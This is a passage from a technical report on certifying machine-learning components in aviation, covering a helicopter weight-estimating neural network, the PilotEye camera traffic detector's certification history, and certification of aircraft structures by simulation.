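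An applicant would demonstrate the three properties with an assurance case, a written argument that starts from a claim such as "the detector is acceptably safe for daylight approaches", divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each and explains why the evidence supports it. The format suits new technology because it does not prescribe activities that may not fit. However, it requires more judgement from reviewers, who have no fixed list of objectives to check and may see entirely different arguments from two applicants. A company that writes its own argument also has a motive to overlook its flaws.

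The two approaches can share most of their evidence, since the datasets, test results and reviews from the W can all support claims in an assurance case. In the assurance case, the company must also state its assumptions explicitly. If the company claims that its ODD includes every condition that matters to the camera, it has to explain why it believes so. A reviewer who has landed between snow banks can then object if the ODD omits that condition.

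## Two neural networks taken towards approval: a weight estimator and a traffic detector

Two projects show what learning assurance demands in practice. Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA built a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. The Swiss company Daedalean and the American avionics manufacturer Avidyne developed a camera system that points out other aircraft to the pilot. The weight estimator is much better documented publicly, down to individual equations, but only the traffic detector is known to have gone through certification audits. Both projects work to DAL C, the strictest level the draft industry standard covers.

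Earlier research targeted lower criticality levels. Dmitriev's 2022 result for low-criticality systems relies on the fact that DO-178C does not require structural coverage or low-level requirements at level D. These are the hardest demands to apply to a neural network, so much of the conflict disappears at that level. The test case was a network that finds and reads airport signs. In 2023, Dmitriev and colleagues raised it to level C by running two dissimilar networks in parallel. Both were research demonstrations, not applications for approval.

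### A weight sensor made of software

Helicopters have no sensor that measures their weight. It is usually estimated with a deliberately pessimistic sum of the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel, passengers and cargo. A more accurate figure would improve terrain warnings and let maintenance staff calculate more precisely how much life remains in the mechanical parts. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that infers the weight from how the helicopter takes off. Its data come from Airbus's worldwide fleet. The team assumes that the function would be DAL C, but did not carry out the safety assessment.

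The network receives 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, sampled twice a second for 25 time steps. That makes 350 numbers covering about 12 seconds. A heavy helicopter needs more power than a light one for the same climb, so these numbers depend partly on weight, but there is no simple formula for calculating the weight from them.

Speed runs from 0 to 90 metres per second and altitude from 0 to 6,000 metres. With raw values, training would give altitude more influence merely because its numbers are larger. The program therefore converts every parameter to a scale from 0 to 1:

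P′ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The limits come from the specified range of each sensor or data source. The smallest and largest values in the training data would be a worse choice, because values from a new flight could fall outside them.

The network's output is also a number from 0 to 1, where 0 stands for the operational empty weight (the aircraft with its crew but no fuel or load) and 1 for the maximum take-off weight. A final step limits the output to this range. The estimate for an overloaded helicopter would therefore be at most the maximum take-off weight, so the estimator could not show whether the crew had exceeded the limit, or by how much. Valot and colleagues do not discuss this consequence.

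### Requirements without a correct answer for each input

Unlike with the overspeed warning, engineers cannot write down the right output for every input here, so Valot and colleagues specify how well the network must perform on average and add several conditions on its arithmetic.

| Property | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | Below 3% of maximum take-off weight | 1.9% |
| Explained variance (R²) | Above 80% | 84.9% |
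| Confidence | 99% probability that the true value of each measure lies within 5% of the measured one | Mean error below 2% and R² above 82.8%, at 99% confidence |
| Numerical stability | The smallest possible change in every input moves the output by less than 0.001 | Met with 16-bit integers and 32-bit floating-point numbers |
| No overflow | No intermediate result exceeds its specified range | Shown by a formal method |
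| Replication | The onboard model gives exactly the same output as the trained model | Met in eight of nine configurations |
| Execution time | Below 1 millisecond | Measured on two avionics processors; speed was not a limiting factor |

For a helicopter with a maximum take-off weight of 3,000 kg, the permitted mean error would be 90 kg. The measured mean error would be 57 kg, less than the weight of a typical adult passenger.

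The mean error alone would be a poor requirement. If most take-offs happened at similar weights, a program that always answered with the fleet's average might pass. Explained variance rules this out:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the true weights and their average)

A program that always predicts the average take-off weight would score zero. The network scores 84.9%, which means its typical error (root mean squared error) is about 39% of the standard deviation of take-off weights. It is clearly useful, though far less accurate than a set of scales would be.

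Valot and colleagues also had to decide where these requirements belong, because they found it unclear how to link the draft ED-324 standard's requirements on the learned component to the high-level software requirements in DO-178C. They treat the two sets as the same. Software testers can then use their normal process up to a point, but a test of the mean error passes or fails on the whole test set rather than on each case.

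### Checking that an input belongs to the ODD

The estimator's ODD sets a lower and an upper limit for each of the 14 parameters. Ordinary software in front of the network marks the output as invalid if an input falls outside these limits. It can also apply rules that reject certain combinations, such as a low value of one parameter with a high value of another. Engineers would add such rules where they had too few training examples or where the network performed badly.

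The main attraction of this check is that it is easy to specify and test. But each value can lie within its limits even when the 12-second sequence is unlike any recorded take-off, so the system's design includes a second learned model that looks for unfamiliar inputs. That model learns without labelled examples, a technique outside the current scope of ED-324, so the draft standard offers no process for developing it. Valot and colleagues leave the model's development to future work.

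### Bounding the arithmetic

The estimator is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory. At each time step t it updates the memory c:

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · c̃_t

Here f_t determines how much of the old memory to keep, c̃_t is the new information, and i_t determines how much of it to add. The network then computes an output from the memory and feeds it into the next step. It reads the take-off both forwards and backwards, and a final layer combines the results into one number. The program resets the memory to zero before every estimate, so earlier flights cannot affect it.

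The original design computes f_t and i_t with the function 1/(1 + e^−x), which lies between 0 and 1 but requires an exponential that takes an avionics processor many operations. The new information passes through max(0, x), which has no upper limit. Because each output feeds into the next step, values could grow too large for the computer's number format.

Valot and colleagues replace both functions with a clamp:

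clamp(x) = min(1, max(0, x))

This is quick to compute and makes the worst case easy to calculate. The memory can now grow by at most 1 per step, so after 25 steps it cannot exceed 25. The sums inside the network also need a limit, which depends on the network's weights, so the team requires the total size of the weights in each group to stay below its value before training. It then applies interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest values each layer could produce from the full range of possible inputs.

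The result covers every input in the range, including untested ones. It rules out an overflow but does not show whether the estimated weight is correct. The clamp also changes the network, so its accuracy may drop and the team may have to train it further.

The evidence for the stability requirement is weaker. The requirement covers every possible input, but the team checked it on samples, including the training data, the test data and points spread across the input range, and then calculated a statistical bound. Samples can miss a region where rounding errors build up.

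### Weights as data, and an exact copy on board

Valot and colleagues store the trained weights as a parameter data item, in a file separate from the program. The file holds plain arrays whose dimensions and ranges they specified in advance. They avoid using the common neural network exchange formats on board because these are not standardised and may not be supported for the decades a helicopter stays in service. The onboard computer checks the file for corruption at every start-up.

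This arrangement lets the company retrain the network and load new weights without changing the code or its certification documents. That would reduce the cost of updates, but the new weights still need their own performance tests, since checks for corruption and range cannot show that the network performs well with them.

The code comes from Scade, a modelling tool with a qualified code generator, so the team does not have to test the generated code line by line. The team then has to show that the network on the helicopter is the same one it tested in the laboratory. Valot and colleagues require a bit-accurate copy, whose output matches the trained model's to the last binary digit, to avoid arguing about how much difference is tolerable. If the copy is exact, the laboratory's performance results apply to it too.

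They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight passed. In the ninth, the compiler had used an instruction that multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once, whereas the trained model had rounded twice. Rounding once is usually more accurate, but it gives a slightly different answer. Turning on the compiler's strict arithmetic option restored the match. A setting unrelated to machine learning can therefore make the installed network's outputs differ from those of the tested one.

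The test for an exact copy compared outputs only on the inputs in the test set, so it does not prove equality for every input. A version that calculates in 16-bit integers can exactly match only a reference that uses the same integers, so the published accuracy applies to that version only if the team measured it on such a reference.

The team timed the network on a 900 MHz NXP processor and a 300 MHz Texas Instruments processor. It ran fastest on the NXP chip with 16-bit integers. The network's loops have a fixed length, so the amount of calculation does not depend on the input. The measured times exclude the scaling of inputs and outputs. A real application would need a worst-case time that allows for delays from memory and from other processor cores. Even so, the tests suggest that a small network can run without the specialised chips that are hard to certify.

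### How many take-offs the test set needs

The confidence requirement leads to a minimum number of test examples. Let m be the mean absolute error and σ the standard deviation of the absolute errors. By the central limit theorem, the average of n independent errors varies around its true value with a standard deviation of about σ/√n, and its distribution approaches the normal curve. In a normal distribution, 99% of values lie within 2.576 standard deviations of the centre. For that interval to fit within 5% of the mean error:

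2.576 · σ/√n ≤ 0.05 · m, so n ≥ (2.576 · σ / (0.05 · m))²

Only the ratio σ/m matters. Suppose the network overestimates as often as it underestimates, and its errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The absolute errors then follow a half-normal distribution, for which:

m = s · √(2/π) ≈ 0.798s and σ = s · √(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.603s

The ratio is about 0.756, which gives n ≥ 1,515. Because s cancels out, this minimum is the same whether the typical error is 20 kg or 200 kg.

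Valot and colleagues calculate from their measurements that they need more than 1,811 samples, and their test set has 2,110. But the figures they print, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a mean error of 0.019, would require about 18,400. The most likely explanation is that the standard deviation is on the network's scale from 0 to 1, while the mean error is a fraction of maximum take-off weight.

The team also used bootstrapping, and the result supports that reading. This method repeatedly draws new samples from the test errors and recalculates the mean each time to measure how much it varies. After 10,000 repetitions, the upper limit for the mean error was below 2%. It would have been closer to 2.2% if the errors had been as widely spread as the literal figures imply. The test set therefore appears large enough for the requirement, provided that the samples are independent.

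### What the average leaves open

A tight estimate of the average error gives little information about rare large errors. If the network is wrong by an average of 1.8% on 2,100 take-offs and by 25% on the other ten, the mean error is still only 1.9%. On the 3,000 kg helicopter, those ten estimates would be wrong by 750 kg. Explained variance is more sensitive to large errors because it squares each error, but it is also an average over the test set and does not limit any single error.

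Verifying a requirement on large errors would take far more data. If a team defined an error above 10% as dangerous and found none in 2,110 independent take-offs, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that such errors occur in fewer than about one take-off in 700. The tolerated probability for a major failure condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The test set is too small to demonstrate a rate that low, though other parts of the system could close some of the gap.

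The direction of an error also matters, but the mean absolute error does not reflect it. If the network underestimates the weight, a terrain warning system could overestimate how well the helicopter climbs and warn the crew too late. Overestimating the weight would more likely cause an unnecessary warning.

Independence is the other weak point. Take-offs by one helicopter share its sensors, its equipment and often its type of mission, so their errors tend to be similar. With k take-offs per helicopter and a correlation ρ between their errors, n take-offs carry about as much information as

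n / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. If the 2,110 samples came from 50 helicopters and the correlation were only 0.1, they would be worth about 410, far short of 1,515. Bootstrapping does not help if it redraws individual take-offs, as it does here. Redrawing whole helicopters would give a more honest interval, and testing on helicopters that contributed nothing to training would be better still.

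The measured errors also depend on the accuracy of the reference weights. Helicopters do not measure their own weight, so the reference weights must come from another source. A systematic mistake in that source would affect both training and testing, so the network's estimates could closely match the reference weights and still be wrong.

Valot and colleagues consider the implementation suitable for critical functions such as onboard alerting. The software evidence supports this better than the statistics do. A requirement on the average error makes sense for maintenance, because wear accumulates over many flights and occasional errors partly cancel. But a warning depends on a single estimate, and the requirements don't limit how wrong that estimate may be.

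### PilotEye: a second pair of eyes

Avidyne (2021) announced its partnership with Daedalean in July 2021. Their product, PilotEye, uses a camera on the aircraft and a neural network to find other traffic. It is meant for small aeroplanes, whose pilots often have to look out of the window to see and avoid other aircraft. Many existing traffic displays depend on radio signals from the other aircraft, so they do not show birds, balloons or gliders that transmit nothing. PilotEye adds these to the display. Hughes reports in Aerospace Testing International that the pilot can also use a tablet to zoom in on the traffic.

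The system only advises, and the pilot is still responsible for looking for traffic and deciding whether to turn. Daedalean chose this modest function deliberately. Sylvain Alarie told Sampson in *Sylvain Alarie, Vice President of Engineering, Daedalean* that a fully autonomous system would have been too much for the authorities to take on first.

Daedalean's *Visual traffic detection*, a product page with the company's own figures from April 2023, gives a tracking rate of more than 95% of all intruders and less than one false alarm per hour. That would be useful as a supplement to the pilot's own lookout, but up to one intruder in twenty could go untracked, and a pilot who came to trust the display might look outside less. Like the weight estimator's mean error, the 95% is an average, so it does not show whether the missed intruders are spread evenly or are mostly, for example, white gliders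 in front of clouds. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association, notes that the system tolerates some dirt and fog but performs worse as visibility falls.

To collect images, Daedalean put cameras in a glider and entered it in a gliding competition, then did the same with a balloon, according to AIN's *Daedalean's AI and Sensor Tech Set to Boost Aircraft Situational Awareness* (2025). It also pasted pictures of aircraft into images of real skies to create more training scenes. Alarie told Sampson that real data are still needed in the end. He expected certification to rely mostly on simulation and bench tests, with a few flights to confirm the results and the human factors.

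To find out whether the display helps or distracts, Daedalean built a complete Robinson R44 helicopter cabin with a wraparound screen. It hired outside pilots, gave them very basic training and had them fly increasingly difficult scenarios. EASA has to do its own version of this assessment.

### The applicant that helped write the method

Daedalean worked with the authorities before it had a product to certify. Its first joint report with EASA, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, introduced the W-shaped process, and EASA called it a first major step in defining learning assurance. Their two joint reports run to more than 200 pages. In 2022, the FAA published a further 140-page report about a joint project on landing guidance for small aircraft. According to Daedalean's *Robust & Safe*, that project included flight tests and examined whether the W-shaped process could also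 satisfy the FAA.

Daedalean therefore knows the method better than almost any other applicant, but it also helped define the standard by which the authorities judge its product. This is hard to avoid when few others have practical experience, and it makes a second authority's involvement more valuable.

Avidyne submitted the application in December 2021, according to Future Transport-News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. It asked the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to already certified aircraft types. EASA validates the project in parallel. In April 2022 the FAA wrote an issue paper for the project and EASA its counterpart, a certification review item.

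Alarie told Sampson that the process has four audits. At the first, the authorities examine the plans. At the second, they check the requirements, the design, and whether the company followed its plans. The third covers verification, and by then the company should have completed about three quarters of the tests on the software, the hardware and the model. The fourth confirms that everything is finished. Both agencies attend in the same room, which Alarie called rare.

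By mid-2025 the project had passed two audits, so the agencies had accepted the plans, the requirements and the design. AOPA reported that the third audit would begin that summer. It matters more for machine learning in general, because the agencies must then decide whether a neural network's test results are good enough. Neither the companies nor the agencies appear to have published its outcome.

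### A certificate that stayed a few months away

Daedalean's 2022 brochure, *The Vision of the Future AI-Enhanced Cockpit*, announced that PilotEye would launch in 2023. In its roadmap, the company also planned certified landing guidance for 2023 and an upgrade to DAL B in 2024 that would let the system land an aircraft in an emergency.

Avidyne's founder, Schwinn, was more cautious and told Hughes that the system's novelty put the target date at "some risk". The date did slip, and Warwick, in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, later reported that Daedalean expected approval by the end of 2024 or early in 2025. By mid-2025 the forecast had moved to the end of that year. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, gave this date to Scerri (2025) in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*. It also appears in AIN's *Situational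 Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, which Daedalean sponsored.

Part of the delay probably comes from being first. Alarie said the authorities had not known what they wanted, so the company had to work it out with them, and he expected a second project to go much faster. The uncertainty also affected sales. Potential customers told Daedalean to come back after certification because they feared EASA would block an installation they had already started.

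The project's focus may also have shifted. Daedalean developed a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, also aimed at DAL C, and applied to EASA for approval to install it on small helicopters. According to a product listing on SourceHere, this version has had more than 1,200 hours of flight testing and can track 36 objects at once. In June 2025, when Alarie spoke of the first certification, he meant the helicopter system on a Robinson. A month earlier, AIN had described the work with Avidyne in the past tense and named Moog as Daedalean's only publicly acknowledged avionics partner.

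As of December 2026, there is no sign that either version has received its certificate, or that the companies have withdrawn their applications. Destinus (2026), the drone manufacturer that now owns Daedalean, calls Daedalean's technology "certified" in a press release, but it doesn't name a certificate, and no other publication supports the claim.

Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean in August 2025 and completed the purchase in January 2026 for 180 million Swiss francs, about $225 million. Destinus said Daedalean would continue to develop AI for civil aviation, but most of its stated plans are military, including navigation without satellite signals, target-seeking for interceptors and cruise missiles, and the coordination of drone swarms. Gouverneur became the group's chief military programme officer. Before the purchase closed, a Destinus spokesperson told AIN that the company was concentrating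 on uncrewed aircraft, "primarily for the defense sector" (*Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean*, 2025). In a March press release, Destinus (2026) described itself as a developer of strike and air defence systems and did not mention the traffic detector.

The civil project may still be under way, but the commercial reasons to finish it have weakened. Daedalean's first customer for the helicopter system was already military. Gouverneur told Scerri that the company was also active in military markets that require no certification, where it could improve its products in real operations. The new owner can sell the technology in those markets without waiting for the remaining audits.

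## Virtual certification: simulation as a substitute for physical tests

Daedalean expected simulations and bench tests to supply most of the evidence for its traffic detector. Manufacturers have also long relied on simulation for wings, seats and fuselages, where no machine learning is involved. Virtual certification, more often called certification by analysis, means using simulation in place of some physical tests to show that a design meets a rule. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a draft memorandum on the structures of large aeroplanes, calls the more common name somewhat inaccurate because it suggests that testing is no longer needed.

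Companies want fewer physical tests because certification is expensive and tests can be dangerous. *Enabling Model-Based Aircraft Certification* (Cook, 2025) puts the cost of certifying the Airbus A350-900 at about 2.4 billion euros, a fifth of the programme's budget. In April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet stalled during a test take-off with one engine idling, and all four people on board died. Accident investigators concluded that a simulation or physics-based analysis could have shown Gulfstream beforehand that its target take-off speed was unachievable (Button, *Aerospace America*).

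### The test pyramid

A structural simulation divides a part into many small elements and approximately solves the equations of mechanics for all of them together. An airflow simulation does the same with the air around the aircraft. Engineers build confidence in these simulations by working up a pyramid of tests.

The bottom level consists of coupons, small samples of material that a machine pulls or bends until they break. The next levels are structural elements and details such as a bolted joint, then subcomponents such as a stiffened panel, then components such as a complete wing. The top level is often the whole aircraft. Each level up has fewer, more complex specimens.

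Engineers test and simulate the specimens at every level and compare the results before moving up to the next. If they simulated only the complete wing and the simulated tip bent 10% less than the real one, the error could come from the material data, a joint, the element size or the way they applied the load. If their simulations of coupons and joints already match the tests, they can rule out many of these causes. EASA also wants analysts to finish their predictions before they see the test results, for much the same reason that machine learning teams keep test data out of training.

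Simulation can't replace coupon tests, because they supply the strength and stiffness values that it needs as inputs. For larger structures, it can reduce the number of tests. Suppose a wing must withstand 2.5 times the force of gravity, with a safety factor of 1.5. The company pulls the wing upwards with cables until the load reaches 3.75 times gravity. It can do this only for the most severe combinations of weight, speed and manoeuvre, so it is already normal practice to cover the milder ones with a simulation checked against the tests.

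Simulation can also provide evidence about situations that no test pilot could safely fly, such as several simultaneous engine failures. The more ambitious goal is to replace flight tests. Rob Gregg, then chief aerodynamicist of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told Button that simulation could eventually do this for half of the conditions flown for certification.

### From a decision to a trustworthy calculation

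A simulation receives credit when an authority accepts its result as evidence of compliance. The applicant must first establish the simulation's credibility, meaning documented grounds for relying on it for a specific decision.

A satellite antenna on top of an airliner is a good example. A streamlined cover, the radome, protects the antenna, and the airflow pushes and pulls on it. Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group*, made this case into a public exercise. The team comes from Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Their radome is about three metres long, and nine pin joints attach it to the fuselage. The decision is whether each joint is strong enough at every flight condition in the exercise, up to the aircraft's maximum dive speed. Engineers express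 the answer as a reserve factor:

reserve factor = strength of the joint / load on the joint

The reserve factor must be at least 1. If the team states the decision first, it knows how accurate the simulation has to be. If the reserve factor is 3, a 10% error in the load is harmless, but at 1.05 the same error could hide a failure.

The next step is verification, which means checking that the computer solves the chosen equations correctly. It has two parts. The first, code verification, is a check for mistakes in the program itself, for instance by running it on problems with a known exact answer. Few realistic problems have one, so developers sometimes invent an answer, calculate which loads would produce it, and check that the program recovers it. They also check how quickly the error shrinks as the elements get smaller. With a second-order method, halving the size of the elements should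 cut the error to a quarter. If the error only halves, something in the program is probably wrong.

EASA does not approve simulation software. It expects the developer to verify the code and keep the evidence, and the same applies to a company that writes its own program. Code verification has to be repeated only when the code changes.

Solution verification applies to every individual calculation. Suppose a second-order simulation predicts a load of 9.6 kilonewtons on one pin, and 9.9 after the engineers halve the size of the elements. The remaining error should be a third of the last change, or 0.1, so the exact solution of the equations is about 10.0 and the finer calculation is wrong by about 1%. This 1% doesn't include any error in the equations themselves, which may describe the real radome poorly.

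### Comparing the simulation with an experiment

Validation asks how well the simulation represents reality for its intended use. Subtracting the measurement from the prediction is not enough, since both are uncertain. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) gives a method in its standard V&V 20. It defines the comparison error E as the simulation result S minus the measured value D:

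E = S − D

This difference mixes the error of the physical model, which engineers want to know, with numerical error, wrong inputs and measurement error. If the last three are independent, their combined uncertainty is:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

Here u_num is the numerical uncertainty, u_input is the uncertainty from inputs such as material stiffness, and u_D is the measurement uncertainty. The model error lies roughly between E − u_val and E + u_val.

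Suppose the simulated pin load is 3% higher than the load measured in a test. The numerical uncertainty is 1%, as in the calculation above, and the input and measurement uncertainties are 2% each:

u_val = √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3%

The model error is therefore between 0 and 6%, within one standard uncertainty, so the simulation probably overestimates the load, which is the safe direction here. V&V 20 uses standard uncertainties, which correspond to one standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true model error falls within this range only about two times in three. For 95% confidence, the engineers have to double the uncertainty, which widens the range to −3% to 9%. At the lower end, the simulation underestimates the load by 3%. A joint with a calculated reserve factor of 1.2 would still be safe, but one with 1.02 would fall just below 1.

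The formula also helps engineers decide where to spend money. Halving the numerical uncertainty with a much finer mesh would reduce u_val only from 3% to 2.9%, whereas halving the measurement uncertainty would reduce it to about 2.4%. And it shows that a simulation can match a crude measurement perfectly and still be badly wrong, because a large u_D leaves room for a large model error.

In practice, structural engineers often use simpler criteria. EASA lists differences between simulation and test that are generally acceptable, though it does not treat them as hard limits:

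| Quantity | Typical acceptable agreement |
|---|---|
| Deformation under load | Within 5% |
| Stress or strain | Within 10% |
| Natural vibration frequency | Within 10% |
| Shape of a vibration | A similarity score of 0.9 or 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match |
| Head injury score in a seat test | Within 100 units |

If the simulation agrees poorly with the tests, engineers may calibrate the model by adjusting its parameters. This is legitimate when new measurements justify the change, for example by giving a better value for the stiffness of a joint. Adjusting parameters without such evidence until the curves match can produce a model that works only for the tests used to tune it, which machine learning engineers would call overfitting.

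### Uncertainty that no single test reveals

The V&V 20 calculation covers one quantity in one experiment, but Bekemeyer and colleagues list 21 sources of uncertainty for the radome as a whole. Some are ordinary variation, such as differences in the dimensions of manufactured parts, and others come from lack of knowledge. For example, nobody knows the exact air pressure inside the radome, so engineers usually calculate the loads for the lowest and highest pressures at its vents.

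A team can describe each uncertain input by a probability distribution, draw thousands of random combinations and run the simulation for each, which gives a distribution of reserve factors instead of a single number. In its 2020 draft, EASA described such methods as mostly confined to research. Companies generally rely on pessimistic inputs and fixed safety factors, which EASA considers practical and acceptable. The safety factors come from experience rather than probability calculations, and they make the structure heavier than it might need to be. A company that wants to reduce them, or to do fewer tests, has to examine its uncertainties more closely.

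### How far the evidence reaches

Even a well-validated model is reliable only within a limited range, and the applicant has to state where that range ends. EASA distinguishes three cases. In the first, the tests cover the most severe loads and the simulation fills in the milder ones, so the applicant does not need to extrapolate. In the second, an approved aircraft gets a higher maximum weight, which puts the new loads somewhat outside the tested range. The old model may still be valid, perhaps with a few extra tests. In the third, the applicant validated a bird strike simulation on a metal structure and now wants to use it on a composite one. This requires new tests because composites break differently.

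The middle case is the most disputed because it requires judging how similar two designs are. One possible rule requires more testing whenever the calculated strain exceeds, say, 80% of the allowed maximum. A series of small changes also needs monitoring, because each may look harmless while together they take the design well outside the validated range.

For the radome, the gap can be easy to miss. A team might measure its airflow simulation's error on a simple bump in a wind tunnel and then assume the same error for a bump on an aircraft. Bekemeyer and colleagues count this step as a separate source of uncertainty.

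The evidence also applies only to one version of the model. A new software release, a different computer or a revised drawing can change the result, so the applicant has to control all of these and check that old results still hold. EASA expects companies to keep enough information to reproduce an analysis, generally for as long as the aircraft type is in service. This can mean keeping obsolete computers as well as the files.

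Record keeping gets harder when several companies each simulate part of an aircraft and want to hide their methods from one another. *Supporting Virtual Aircraft Certification via Provenance* (Ruß, Schreiber et al., 2025) proposes a shared record that holds only digital fingerprints of the files that pass between companies. An authority could use it to confirm that each company worked from the right inputs, then ask that company privately for the details. Matching fingerprints show only that two files are identical, so the contents could still be wrong.

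Finally, the applicant and the authority have to agree on the validation strategy, preferably at the start of the project. The applicant presents the strategy, including which tests it will run and how closely the simulation must match the results. If the authority rejects the simulation two years later, the applicant may have to build a test specimen it didn't budget for.

### Attempts to widen the use of simulation

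Several projects have tried to turn these steps into a common method. *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (Mauery et al., 2021), written for NASA, sets out a 20-year vision and a plan for developing better ways to quantify uncertainty. It suggests the addition of an antenna radome as a use case. In the same year, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published a recommended practice with six tasks for applicants who want to replace flight tests (AIAA, 2021). It is intended for aircraft performance, handling, static loads and aeroelastic stability (freedom from dangerous vibration in the airflow).

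Helicopters pose a further problem because many of their certification rules concern handling, which depends on the pilot as well as the machine. The EU-funded project Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation (RoCS) developed a process for certifying helicopters by simulation. Politecnico di Milano led the project (Quaranta, *Workshop on Certification by Simulation of Rotorcraft*, 2023). Engineers start with a paragraph of the rules and work out what a simulation must be able to do to show compliance with it. During this process they also assess influence, predictability and credibility, which mean roughly how much the decision depends on the simulation, how far it has to predict beyond the flight-test data, and how much confidence its results deserve (*Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process*, 2023).

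The RoCS team tried the process in four case studies, using simulation models and flight-test data from the manufacturer Leonardo. Van ’t Hoff, White and colleagues describe one of these studies, which examined whether a pilot can keep control at low speed. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project also aimed to develop simulators cheap enough for small helicopter companies and to find out whether simulation could reduce testing for the next generation of tiltrotors.

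DLR runs the Virtual Product House in Bremen, where its institutes work with companies and authorities on virtual design, testing and certification. Its follow-on project developed virtual and physical components for hydrogen tanks and for wing moveables, such as flaps (DLR's *Virtual Product House (VPH)*). A flap is a good demonstration because the engineering disciplines involved depend on each other. Air pressure bends the flap, the bending changes the pressure, and the drive has to move the flap against both. The physical components are needed to validate the simulations. DLR describes complete virtual certification as a long-term goal.

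### How much credit authorities give

Simulation has helped certify structures for decades, but authorities rarely let it replace a test they would otherwise require. In 2025, Bekemeyer and colleagues wrote that certification still rests fundamentally on physical testing, whether for a minor modification or a new aircraft. Antenna installations are the best-known exception. Companies have certified large ones by analysis since the early 2000s, including on the Airbus A330-200 and the Boeing 737-8. EASA and the FAA accept airflow simulations as evidence that a radome will not cause excessive vibration. FAA guidance also covers which changes to an aircraft seat a company may justify with a validated crash simulation.

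These are small changes to designs that the authorities already know. Willem Doeland, a structures specialist at EASA, told Button that the need for tests grows "the further you move away from where you are comfortable". EASA decides each case separately, and Doeland said the FAA thinks the same way.

They are cautious partly because airflow simulations are least accurate in the conditions where many of the hardest flight tests take place. Near the stall, air separates from the wing and becomes turbulent. The usual simulation method, RANS, calculates the average flow and approximates the effect of turbulence. Juan Alonso of Stanford University, a co-author of the NASA guide, told Button that the maximum lift predicted by RANS can differ by 10 to 15% from that predicted by a more detailed method. Because lift grows with the square of speed, this changes the calculated minimum take-off speed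 by about 5 to 7%, or 6 to 8 knots at 120 knots. The detailed method takes about ten times as long as RANS to simulate cruise, and it needs a supercomputer near the stall.

Many rules cover what happens after something breaks, but Cook, an engineer at Northrop Grumman, notes that modelling work has concentrated on aircraft that function normally. Cook also points to a cautious culture at the FAA, and to certification staff who may lack the skills or even the software to examine a complex model.

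There is also no agreement on how certain a simulation has to be. Bekemeyer and colleagues leave that question out of their exercise because it needs further discussion with the authorities. Alonso told Button that a simulation should show with at least 99.9999% certainty that the aircraft meets its safety threshold, but also that a simulation need only be as good as a flight test. These standards are hard to reconcile because no flight test meets the first. Pulling one wing to 3.75 times gravity doesn't meet it either, because the test shows only that that wing held.

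The second standard is more reasonable, since authorities already accept tests on that basis. The first would also be very hard to meet, because random sampling would need about three million simulated cases without a failure, by the same calculation that gave 30,000 approaches for the runway detector. In 2022, Alonso expected 100,000 runs to become fairly normal within 10 to 15 years. More efficient sampling can reduce the number needed, but even unlimited runs would not reveal a mistake in the equations, because every run would repeat it.

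Official guidance remains incomplete. EASA published its draft memorandum in July 2020, and its *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* still listed the draft at the comment review stage in December 2025. Companies have meanwhile proposed their own scales for rating models. Northrop Grumman's has nine levels, based on the quality of a model's data, how thoroughly others have reviewed it and how well its uncertainty is known. The company suggests that a model should reach level 8 before anyone uses it for certification by analysis. Teams from industry and research are due to present their solutions to the radome exercise in January 2027, which should show how far their uncertainty estimates agree.

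### What a learned model lacks

Engineers can trust a validated simulation between its test points mainly because it contains known physical laws. If they have measured a wing at 60% and 100% of its design load, they have good reason to trust the calculation at 80%, because forces must balance at every load. The tests mostly have to check the parts of the model that the engineers approximated, such as the stiffness of joints. They also show how large the error is. The agreed range of use keeps the company from relying on the model far from the measurements.

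A model that learns only from data has no such laws built in. A network trained on the same wing tests could be correct at both measured loads and still give an absurd answer at 80%. Enlarging the network is not equivalent to refining a mesh, because a larger network does not approach the exact solution of any known equation. Its error can be measured, as the helicopter weight estimator showed, but each measurement is evidence about a smaller range of nearby inputs than it would be for a physics-based simulation. A company can also restrict such a model to an ODD, but an input can meet every stated limit and still be unlike the tested ones.

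The difference is partly one of degree. The turbulence formulas in an airflow simulation are approximations too, and engineers chose some of their constants to fit experiments. Near the stall, where the result depends heavily on these formulas, authorities are also reluctant to accept the simulation. Alonso would use machine learning to improve such approximations but not to replace the whole simulation. The program would still use the laws of motion, and the learned part would cover only what engineers already had to estimate.

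## Testing learned components in simulation

Each test of a learned component is evidence about only a small range of nearby inputs, so developers need many more tests than they can run in flight, and they run most of them in simulation. In structural certification, the simulation predicts how the aircraft's parts will behave. When engineers test a learned component, the simulator instead produces the situations the component must handle, such as another aircraft on a collision course or a runway in haze. A misleading result can therefore come from the component or from the simulator.

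### From the ODD to a test and back

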